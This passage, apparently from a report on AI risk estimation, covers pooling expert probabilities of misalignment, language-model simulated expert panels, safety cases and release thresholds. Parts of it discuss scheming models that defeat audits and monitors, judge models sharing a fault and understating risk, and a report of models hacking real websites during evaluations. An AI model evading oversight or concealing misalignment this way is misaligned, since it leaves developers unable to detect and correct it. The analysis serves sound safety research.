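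Other methods start with the logarithmic pool and move the result away from 50%, because forecasters with different private information are usually too cautious as a group. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review, describes a method that takes the geometric mean of the odds and scales it by a factor fitted to past forecasts. The factor that gave the best Brier score was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921.

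Multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by this factor changes our two experts' pooled estimate from 1.7% to 0.9% at the low end of the range and to about 1 in 8 million at the high end. The second figure is absurd, since one of the experts thinks the probability is 20%. The adjustment works when people have reached similar conclusions from different evidence, but it has no justification when they have reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

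When experts estimate quantities instead of single events, the analyst should be careful about averaging the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert thinks an audit catches 10% to 20% of misaligned models and another thinks it catches 80% to 90%. Averaging the ends gives 45% to 55%, a narrow range that both experts consider almost impossible. Averaging their whole distributions keeps both possibilities. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, averaging quantiles gave a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 cases and below 0.001 in nine.

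None of this shows which rule is best for the prior on a single model. Researchers can compare the rules on forecasting questions because the answers eventually become known. To find out whether 10.1% or 1.7% is closer to the truth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, an analyst would need to know whether each of about 75 comparable, separately trained models was misaligned. A rule's success in forecasting elections or benchmark scores is weak evidence about how well it works when experts disagree this much and few of the forecasters have private information.

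### SHELF and the rational impartial observer

Some methods replace the pooling formula with a discussion. One is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, criticises pooled distributions because they don't represent the beliefs of any real or imagined person. He also reports a proof that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements.

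A SHELF workshop usually has four to eight experts. They help compile a dossier of the evidence, then each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the quantity. The facilitator reveals the judgments, and the experts explain their reasons and debate their differences. Finally, they agree on what a "rational impartial observer" (RIO, as O'Hagan calls it) would believe after seeing their judgments and hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to adopt RIO's view, so a sceptic can accept that an outsider would take the other side's arguments more seriously than he does.

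O'Hagan says that groups he has worked with have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution. This may be partly because he advises against inviting people with very firm opinions, even leading experts, and suggests asking them to submit their views in writing instead. On misalignment, this advice would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about the subject from the discussion.

With our two camps, RIO's estimate would probably fall somewhere between 0.12% and 20%. But the group could easily repeat its original disagreement when discussing what RIO would believe. The sceptics might say that an impartial observer would distrust long theoretical arguments, and the concerned experts might say that an impartial observer would find them persuasive. If they settle on 3%, nobody can check whether they agreed about what RIO would believe or just negotiated a compromise.

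O'Hagan recommends asking for the group's judgment in a different format from the individual ones, partly to discourage haggling. The facilitator should also challenge any group answer that is more certain than the individual answers justify. In his example, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. They agreed that a rational impartial observer (RIO) would give a 20% chance of an increase above 4%, though only one had individually given less than 25%. The experts had reasons for this, but O'Hagan acknowledges that the written record leaves them out, so a reader can't tell whether the figure is defensible.

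It is also unclear whether SHELF gives more accurate answers than a pooling formula. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which of the leading protocols is best, because a proper test would have to randomly assign many experts to different protocols and ask them many questions whose answers later became known.

### SSHAC and the range of defensible views

Seismologists faced a similar split in the 1980s, when two major studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States produced very different results. Experts within each study also disagreed. The US government and the electricity industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that the results differed because of differences in procedure rather than in the science.

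SSHAC originally aimed to represent the views of the "informed technical community". An NRC glossary describes this community as hypothetical, because real experts may not know the data that a particular study has collected. The NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), replaced this goal with representing the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

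The guidance separates people who argue for a view from people who judge it. In the more elaborate studies, a team of evaluators collects the relevant data and models, then holds a workshop at which "proponent experts" defend rival models against criticism. The evaluators then build a tree with a weighted branch for each model they consider defensible. A peer review panel follows the whole process and checks that the team considered every serious view and justified its weights. According to the guidance, no quantitative test can prove that the team has captured the right range.

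For misalignment, the two camps would supply the proponents, and evaluators from neither camp would set the weights. If the evaluators gave the concerned camp's branch a weight of 30%, the average would be about 6.1%, and they would publish it with the full distribution. This average is a linear pool, but its weights reflect how well each side defended its model rather than how many panelists it had.

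Finding evaluators whom both camps trust would be the hard part. SSHAC also tells evaluators to remove indefensible views instead of giving them a small weight to be inclusive. In earthquake science, data and physics rule out many models. On misalignment, some members of each camp would call the other's estimate indefensible, and removing one estimate would change the average from 6.1% to either 20% or 0.12%. The evaluators should therefore keep both estimates unless they can point to a specific error in one.

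### One figure or one per camp

The analyst could also publish a separate result for each camp. A strong argument for this is that the combined figures of 10.1% and 1.7% both hide the split, as an agreed figure would. Separate results also let anyone update each camp's prior with that camp's own likelihoods when new evidence arrives.

The analyst can go further and show how much each part of the disagreement matters. This table gives the probability of misalignment after five independent passes, for each combination of prior and view of the audit in the earlier example:

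| Prior | Misaligned models pass 86% of the time | Misaligned models pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 1.0% |
| 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.005% |

A developer can see from this, but not from any pooled figure, that settling the dispute about audits could lower the concerned expert's estimate from 13% to 1%.

To report estimates by camp, an analyst has to decide who belongs in each one. Estimates of AI risk spread fairly evenly between the extremes, so any dividing line is partly arbitrary, and an analyst who draws it after seeing the answers can choose how far apart the camps look. It is safer to group people by their answers to a question asked beforehand, such as whether they think misaligned models usually recognise audits, or to publish every individual estimate.

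Reporting a range, such as "0.12% to 20%", avoids the need to sort experts into camps. But adding experts can never narrow the range, and one person with an extreme view can set either end. A range also omits how many people hold each view and how well they defended it.

The main objection to both formats is that the developer still has to release the model or hold it back. Suppose it would release a model only if the probability of misalignment were below 1% (a later section discusses where such thresholds come from). The sceptic's figure is below that and the concerned expert's is far above it, so the developer has to weigh the two estimates. If it releases the model, it is acting as if the concerned expert had less than about a 4.4% chance of being right, because a linear pool with that weight on her estimate comes to 1%.

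O'Hagan says that people who consult several experts are in effect trying to find out what a rational, impartial observer would believe. An analyst who refuses to combine the estimates leaves the combining to an executive who has probably spent much less time on the evidence and may have a financial interest in the answer.

The analyst should publish the separate results and at least two pooled figures, and name the pooling rule used for each. The 4.4% is also worth publishing, because executives may find it hard to say whether the probability of misalignment is above 1%, but they can be asked to defend giving one camp less than a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

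## Language models as stand-ins for expert panels

Publishing a separate result for each camp takes more estimates than publishing a single result, and experts' time is already scarce. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Some researchers have therefore asked language models the questions instead. Lorenz and Fritz used five simulated experts to repeat the cybercrime pilot described earlier. The repeat took five minutes and cost $1.69.

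Simulated panels also make it easy to remove evidence. A person who has read an audit report can't forget it, but an analyst can start a new model session without the report. If the panel's probability of misalignment is 10% without the report and 4% with it, the implied likelihood ratio is 3 to 8. In a third session, the analyst can ask for the two likelihoods directly and check whether they give the same ratio.

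### How a simulated panel works

One language model usually plays every expert. For questions about cyberattacks, Lorenz and Fritz had the model play a network defender, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, the model gets the same question and evidence, and separately produces an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.

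The rest follows an ordinary Delphi, except that the model also acts as the facilitator. It summarises the estimates and arguments without saying which role gave them, and each role then revises or keeps its estimate.

Barrett and colleagues proposed an early version in February 2025. They wanted probabilities for the doubts that reviewers raise about a safety case, and thought outsiders would find the figures more credible if they could reproduce them. They tested the method on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, then applied it to doubts about an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They concluded only that the approach deserves further investigation. The models available to them were older than those in the tests below, so their results are a poor guide to what simulated panels can do now. Reproducible figures can also be wrong,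 since a model that is wrong about cyberattacks will produce similar errors each time it is run.

The December 2025 cyber-risk study relied much more heavily on simulated panels, using them for eight of its nine kinds of attack. Most of its results therefore depend on how well simulated experts can replace real ones.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested this on three benchmarks of hacking skill: Cybench, BountyBench (finding, exploiting and patching flaws in real systems) and CyberGym (writing programs that demonstrate a vulnerability). They hid one AI agent's known success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. The table gives the results for the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order, with errors in percentage points.

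| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, was clearly worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74.

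These correlations are impressive, but the BountyBench figures are high partly because patching a flaw is obviously easier than finding one. An analyst who guessed the average for each type of task would get a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was only 0.71. The panels gave just one round of estimates in these tests, so the results don't show whether feedback and revision help.

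On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer assessing its newest and most capable model will often be in this position.

The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. This is a serious weakness for safety decisions, where the upper end of a range can matter more than the best guess.

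The panels did use the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing close to the average of the visible rates would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high rate lowers the average of the rest. Most of the information came from the agents' names, so the models may have memorised published scores.

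To check whether the models had memorised the Cybench scores, Lorenz and Fritz asked the two leading models for them without showing any other results. The average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, several times larger than the panels' errors. The panels also did nearly as well on agents whose scores came out after the models' training data ended. This is good evidence against memorisation, although the panels still relied on what the models had learned about the named agents. A simulated panel on misalignment might similarly rely on a developer's reputation, which an analyst could test by removing the developer's name from the file.

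### Three human studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In the cybercrime pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5.0 percentage points from those of Group A, the more worried of the two human groups. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from Group B's by at least 11.6. GPT-5.1 largely reproduced one group's view, which is very weak evidence that the group is right.

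In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' medians were close to the human ones for probabilities but not always for counts. For the number of attackers with the most capable AI, the baseline was 10. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. The two models gave similar reasons for a limit on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so the reasons didn't explain the gap.

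The reasons for a gap were easier to find for ransom payments. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000, but the question asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts answered with the amount for victims who pay. On both models, four of the five roles multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. This fits the literal wording better, but the risk model included the payment rate as a separate step, so an analyst who used these answers would have counted the 30% twice. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every role's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

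The revision round had made this problem worse. One of the Claude Opus 4.1 roles had started from $550,000, as the researchers intended, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed that the estimate was unusually high. The reason it gave was that it was an outlier. The same false convergence can happen in a human Delphi. The figure of $165,000 did not appear in the Opus panel's written reasons either. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause only in the model's reasoning trace, the working it produces before its answer.

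This example suggests that simulated panels are useful as rehearsals, in which an analyst can find and fix ambiguous questions before human experts see them. The whole ransomware exercise cost about $11 with GPT-5.1, so an analyst can afford to run one.

The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 observations from after 2018, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new observations put each ice sheet's contribution within 0.2 mm of the earlier trend. It is unclear whether they justify such a large change in forecasts for 2300, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that they do. The experiment shows that the panel responds to new evidence, but an analyst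 using it to estimate likelihoods also needs it to respond by the right amount.

Across the three studies, the simulated panels came closest to the human panels on questions near a known baseline and diverged as the questions moved further from it, but misalignment has no known baseline.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. AIRO takes the median of separate forecasts from four leading models rather than assigning several roles to one model. At launch in September 2026, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

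The main question is whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares the launch forecasts with those of the institute's human experts, who answered a similar question in May and June.

| Catastrophe by the end of | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

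A few weeks later, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. A change this small may have little to do with the danger. At launch, the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. AIRO chooses its models by their scores on an index of AI capabilities, so a newly released model can replace one of the four and move the median even if nothing else has changed. The institute also publishes each model's forecasts, so readers can check for this.

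The main evidence for trusting AIRO is that in July 2026 an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. Parity here means no statistically detectable difference, as a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026). He also warns that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning.

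Success on questions that resolve soon doesn't show that a language model can forecast catastrophes decades away. Harford points out that AIRO also forecasts smaller losses of money and life, which people can observe and which might be evidence about larger risks. This approach could work well for cybercrime, where small attacks are common, but it would work badly for a scheming model, which might cause no small losses before a large one.

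Forecasts about AI may be particularly unreliable. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, shortly before OpenAI claimed to have solved one. If AIRO's models also underestimate AI progress, their risk forecasts could be too low, because those forecasts rise with AI capabilities. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast for the next six months.

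That figure depends on the models' skill at conditional forecasting, which is also doubtful. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested this about a year earlier, and the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. The result of that test will matter more for misalignment than parity on ordinary questions, because every likelihood is a conditional probability.

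The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that people tend to assume such probabilities come from a validated method, when they may be only guesses. A dashboard that reports 0.47% every week could easily strengthen that impression. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents automated forecasting more modestly, as a "promising supplement to human elicitation".

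### Shared errors and borrowed numbers

Asking one model to play fifty experts produces far fewer than fifty independent opinions. In the repeated ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. If the errors of any two roles have a correlation of 0.9, the average of fifty roles is about as reliable as the average of 1.1 independent estimates, and adding more roles barely improves it.

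Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and by the disagreement between models, because feedback makes the final spread too narrow. Using models from several developers is therefore a better check than adding roles, but it is only a partial one because those models were trained on much of the same text.

Telling some roles to think like sceptics and others like concerned experts might reproduce the gap between the human camps without the reasoning behind it, in which case an analyst couldn't use the simulated camps to find cruxes. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a similar instruction doesn't work, because a model asked to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the view implies.

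The models' training data probably also includes the camps' published numbers. A simulated panel's estimate of 10% may therefore repeat the AI Impacts median, in which case an analyst who treats it as a new opinion will count the survey twice. The memory test for Cybench can't show whether this has happened, because it compares remembered scores with true ones, and nobody knows the true answer about misalignment. The analyst can instead give the panel several files that describe very different training methods and test results. If the estimate stays near 10% whatever the file contains, the panel is probably repeating a number. Asking about a newly defined behaviour, such as the fault-insertion trial in the earlier example, also helps because there are no published estimates to copy.

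Web access makes it easier for a model to copy human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had published its human panel's forecasts before AIRO's launch, so AIRO's models could have looked them up, and any agreement between the two may not be independent. With web access turned off, a model whose training data end before an audit can't have been trained on the result. This gives it an advantage over human experts who know the result and have to imagine not knowing it when they give a prior.

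Likelihoods are safer than priors to elicit from language models, because there are fewer published figures for the models to repeat and blind audits can test some of the answers. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many AI forecasting systems still read all the evidence together before producing a forecast, and proposes a system that elicits likelihoods and combines them. With such a system, an analyst studying misalignment could replace the model's prior with each camp's own.

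### When the judge may share the fault

A misaligned model might have a reason to distort its estimates about misalignment, even though models have no obvious reason to distort estimates of ransom payments or sea levels. A scheming model could predict benchmark scores honestly and understate only the danger from models like itself, so good results on the tests above wouldn't rule out this distortion. The distortion could also be unintentional. If a company's training has led its models to treat some harmful shortcut as normal, another model from the same company may fail to recognise the shortcut as a warning sign.

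Suppose a simulated panel reviews a model's transcripts and approves 95% of aligned models and 50% of misaligned ones. As with the earlier audit, approval would lower a 10% prior probability of misalignment to 5.5%. Now suppose that when the reviewed model is misaligned, the model simulating the panel has a 50% chance of sharing its fault, in which case it always approves. The panel would then approve 75% of misaligned models, and approval would lower the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 8.1%. If the two models always shared the fault, approval would not lower the probability.

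The best protection is to use a judge from a different developer, trained in a different way. The four models AIRO used at launch came from two companies, so they would be a poor choice for judging either company's next model. An older, weaker model is less likely to be capable of scheming, but it may understand the evidence less well.

The analyst can test for this fault by giving the panel a mix of transcripts from benign and deliberately misaligned models, without revealing which model produced each one. If the panel misses more of the misaligned models from its own family than from others, its approval of a model from that family deserves less weight. But a capable scheming model on the panel might recognise the test and answer honestly until it assesses a real case. Reading the panel's reasoning traces could help, as it did with the ransom question, although a schemer might also leave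 its motives out of them.

Lorenz and Fritz claim only that their method can estimate specified quantities from a supplied file of evidence. They accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove the estimates right, but reply that this limitation is inherent in the task and familiar from human elicitation. That is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody knows the true values, but the comparison with human elicitation doesn't address the worry that simulated judges may share a fault with the model under review, because human experts haven't gone through the same training as that model. Until blind tests show that simulated judges can recognise misalignment in models related to them, people should supply the prior, and simulated panels should be used only to rehearse questions, check consistency and propose testable likelihoods.

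## Using elicited probabilities in a safety decision

A developer deciding what to do with a model can use a panel's priors and likelihoods in a safety case, which breaks the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. The panel gives its confidence in each of the lowest-level claims, and the analyst combines the figures.

### Seven claims at 99.3%

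Barrett and colleagues work through a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that if a model enables a new type of attack, the company will find out and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five more, and the company to shut the model down within another day. The seven inputs are these three claims, a side-claim for each that the evidence supports it, and a further side-claim that the three steps are enough.

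If the seven claims are independent and all of them are needed, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. To reach 95% overall with the same confidence p in each:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and a full safety case has many more.

Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method, which adds up the probabilities that each of the seven claims is false. If these total 5%, the overall confidence is at least 95%, so each claim again needs about 99.3% confidence if the 5% is split equally. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the cautious one doesn't need it, because the probability that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

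The table shows how much dependence can matter.

| Confidence in each of seven claims | Lowest possible overall | If independent | If all are true or false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93.2% | 99% |

Claims in a real case usually depend on some of the same things. In the cyberattack example, the same team and budget may support all three steps, so if one works, the others probably do too. This dependence raises the overall figure, but never above the confidence in the weakest claim.

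In the earlier audit example, one pass left a 94.5% probability that the model was not misaligned. A safety case that depends on this claim can't reach 95% confidence, however strong the rest of it is. Raising the probability to 99.3% would take five independent passes of the same audit.

A low overall figure doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. If monitoring takes two days but the revision takes only three, the company can still shut the model down in time. Multiplying probabilities also gives more thorough arguments lower figures, as with Carlsmith's premises. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose framework Barrett and colleagues use, let analysts correct for this by raising the figure by hand, which brings back unstructured judgment at the last step. They recommend calculating overall probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and a model that could sabotage its developer's safety research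 is not one of those.

### Alternative arguments and common causes

A developer can be much more confident in a claim when it has two separate arguments for it and needs only one to work. Suppose the first argument is that audits would have revealed any misalignment, and the second is that monitoring would stop a misaligned model from doing serious harm. If each has an 80% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%.

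Here, dependence between the arguments lowers the chance that at least one is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise both audits and monitoring well enough to defeat them. If each argument still has a 20% chance of failing overall, but they fail independently when the model lacks this ability, the chance that at least one is sound is about 89%, compared with 96% if they were fully independent.

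A *Bayesian network* can represent this. Like the MTAIR map, it has nodes joined by arrows, and each node has a table of conditional probabilities. The panel's prior goes into the misalignment node, and its likelihoods go into the tables for the audit results.

Including common causes means asking the panel more questions. Suppose a network has four yes-or-no nodes: misalignment, test recognition and the results of two audits. If recognition depends on misalignment, and each audit result depends on both, the experts have to supply 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 probabilities. Adding another yes-or-no cause to an audit result doubles the number of probabilities needed for that result, so the analyst should include only the common causes that could change the decision.

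### Where a threshold comes from

Some industries have published safety thresholds. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie argues that no such figure makes sense for alignment, which lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. He recommends requiring stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and irreversible. But this principle doesn't determine how strong the evidence must be, and a developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

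The developer can derive a threshold from what it stands to gain and lose. If releasing an aligned model does an amount of good B, releasing a misaligned one does an amount of harm L, and holding back counts as zero, release is worthwhile only if the probability of misalignment is below

B / (B + L)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%. Putting a value on the harm is partly an ethical judgment.

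A researcher on the MTAIR project, in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends setting thresholds first, because a probability of catastrophe matters only where it bears on a specific decision. Setting them early also makes it harder to move them when the result is inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 report, expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

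### When the camps' disagreement matters

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs across the range that the experts defend and checking whether the decision changes. Take the two experts whose priors for a model were 20% and 0.12%, and an audit that 95% of aligned models and 19% of misaligned ones would pass. With a threshold of 1%, they reach these decisions:

| Audit result | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
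|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4.8%, hold back | 0.024%, release |
| Fail | 80%, hold back | 1.9%, hold back |

If the model passes, whether to release it depends on which camp is right. If it fails, the camps' estimates still differ by a factor of about 40, but both would hold the model back, so the developer doesn't have to decide which is right.

The analyst then varies the likelihoods. If aligned models fail the audit 10% of the time instead of 5%, the sceptic's estimate after a failure is just under 1%, and she would release the model. So after a failure, the developer should first check how often the audit raises false alarms. After a pass, the false-alarm rate hardly matters. Even if aligned models always passed, the concerned expert's estimate after a pass would still be 4.5%. She would agree to a release only if the audit caught more than about 96% of misaligned models.

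Analysts can also vary all the inputs at once. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates accounts for uncertainty about each input instead of using single values. He estimates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and prefers to emphasise that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

A developer should be careful with statements that the rate of misalignment is "more likely than not" below a threshold. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a training recipe produces misaligned models 0.1% of the time, and a 40% chance that it produces them 10% of the time. The rate is probably far below the threshold, but the next model has about a 4% chance of being misaligned, so the developer should hold it back.

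### Choosing the next test

A further test helps a developer decide only if at least one possible result would change the decision. The *value of information* is how much better the developer expects to do by seeing the result before deciding.

Suppose the benefit of releasing an aligned model is 1, the harm from releasing a misaligned one is 99, and the developer's probability of misalignment is 2%. Without further evidence it would hold the model back and gain nothing. With the audit just described, it would release the model after a pass, and its expected gain would be

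0.98 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.19 × 99 ≈ 0.55

The developer should therefore be willing to give up as much as 55% of the benefit of a successful release to get this audit. The audit is worth only about 0.05 to the sceptic, because she would have released the model without it and gains only the chance of catching a mistake. It is worth nothing to the concerned expert, because she would hold the model back whatever the result.

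An informative test has no value for a decision if none of its results would change that decision. If misaligned models passed the audit 50% of the time, a pass would lower the developer's probability of misalignment from 2% to 1.06%, which is still just above the threshold. Two independent audits of this kind would together be worth 0.39, because two passes would lower the probability to about 0.6%, which is below the threshold.

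These values depend on the prior, which the camps dispute, so the analyst should calculate them separately for each camp. Here the concerned expert's result is a reason to develop a much better audit instead of running the existing one.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a simpler way to rank the doubts reviewers raise about a safety case. The developer starts with doubts that are likely to prove correct, are easy to investigate and would greatly affect confidence in the case. It still has to deal with all of them before release, but finding a fatal flaw early saves the work of investigating the rest.

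A developer comparing possible tests should also consider changing how it trains the model or limiting what the model can access, since either may be a better next step than a test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for AI that rely mainly on the developer having found nothing wrong with the finished system. It argues that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of that process.

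### How developers rate the risk now

No AI developer appears to have published probabilities of misalignment obtained by structured elicitation. Anthropic publishes verbal ratings instead. In its pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and two colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models that would substantially contribute to later catastrophes. Two other colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it independently. Anthropic (2025) says it then edited the draft to clarify the existing situation, not to introduce new safeguards. This written argument with peer review is much better than an unexplained rating, but it isn't an elicitation.

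Anthropic has since rated several models by comparison with others. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and refers to the company's earlier rating of "very low" for Claude Fable 5. If the Fable 5 rating was wrong, the comparison repeats the error.

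Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has some of the structure of a Bayesian argument without the numbers. It begins with prior expectations and then turns to the alignment assessment. The prior expectations are based on experience with earlier models, training incentives, and the difficulty of producing coherently misaligned models for research.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell from this change that the incidents raised the company's estimate of the risk, but not whether they doubled it or multiplied it by ten.

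According to Mowshowitz, the August rating concerns the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. Misalignment here is a property of a single computation in a given context, not of the model as a whole. The rating is therefore also not a probability that a model is misaligned, and it can't be used as a prior for that. Anthropic divides the expected harm by type of misalignment and breaks each part into three quantities that a panel could estimate: the probability that such misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

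Anthropic concludes that the report's eight main claims imply a "very low" risk along the pathways it considers, but it rates the risk "low" because of increased uncertainty. Readers could check that adjustment if it were expressed in probabilities. Suppose a company thinks the chance of serious harm is 0.1% if its argument is sound and 5% if it isn't, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The overall chance of serious harm is then 0.59%, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

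The claims also depend heavily on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models had strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would fail too. More evidence for those other claims would therefore add little confidence unless it also bore on covert capabilities.

Mowshowitz similarly objects to the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. If such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it, and so is less likely to prevent the harm. In a structured elicitation, experts would have to estimate the probability of prevention given that the misalignment exists and the company has missed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice covert misbehaviour. Its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations, including three incidents in which they hacked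 real websites, and the company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Outsiders can challenge a verbal rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for a different risk, that a model automates research and development. But without a number, a reviewer can't easily show how far the rating should move. The trust that can request an outside review of the August report had not requested one.

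### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think numbers can make a safety decision worse. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024 and reposted in 2026, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do. The second is to reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. The third is to rely on judgment, which they say is the only option for human extinction caused by AI. They regard the resulting figures as guesses that people mistake for measurements.

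They also deny that a good track record could justify such figures. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

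These numbers are much smaller if both forecasters answer the same questions, as members of a panel do. With the logarithmic score, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is far more than anyone could ask about misaligned systems.

For a single model, the argument is stronger against the prior, which nobody can check against comparable cases, than against the likelihoods, which blind audits can partly test.

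Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject. In the 2026 preface on AI as Normal Technology, they add that it is generally good to quantify forecasts. A developer deciding whether to release its own model is a private decision-maker, but people outside the company bear much of the risk, so they have a good claim to an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, which a well-documented elicitation does.

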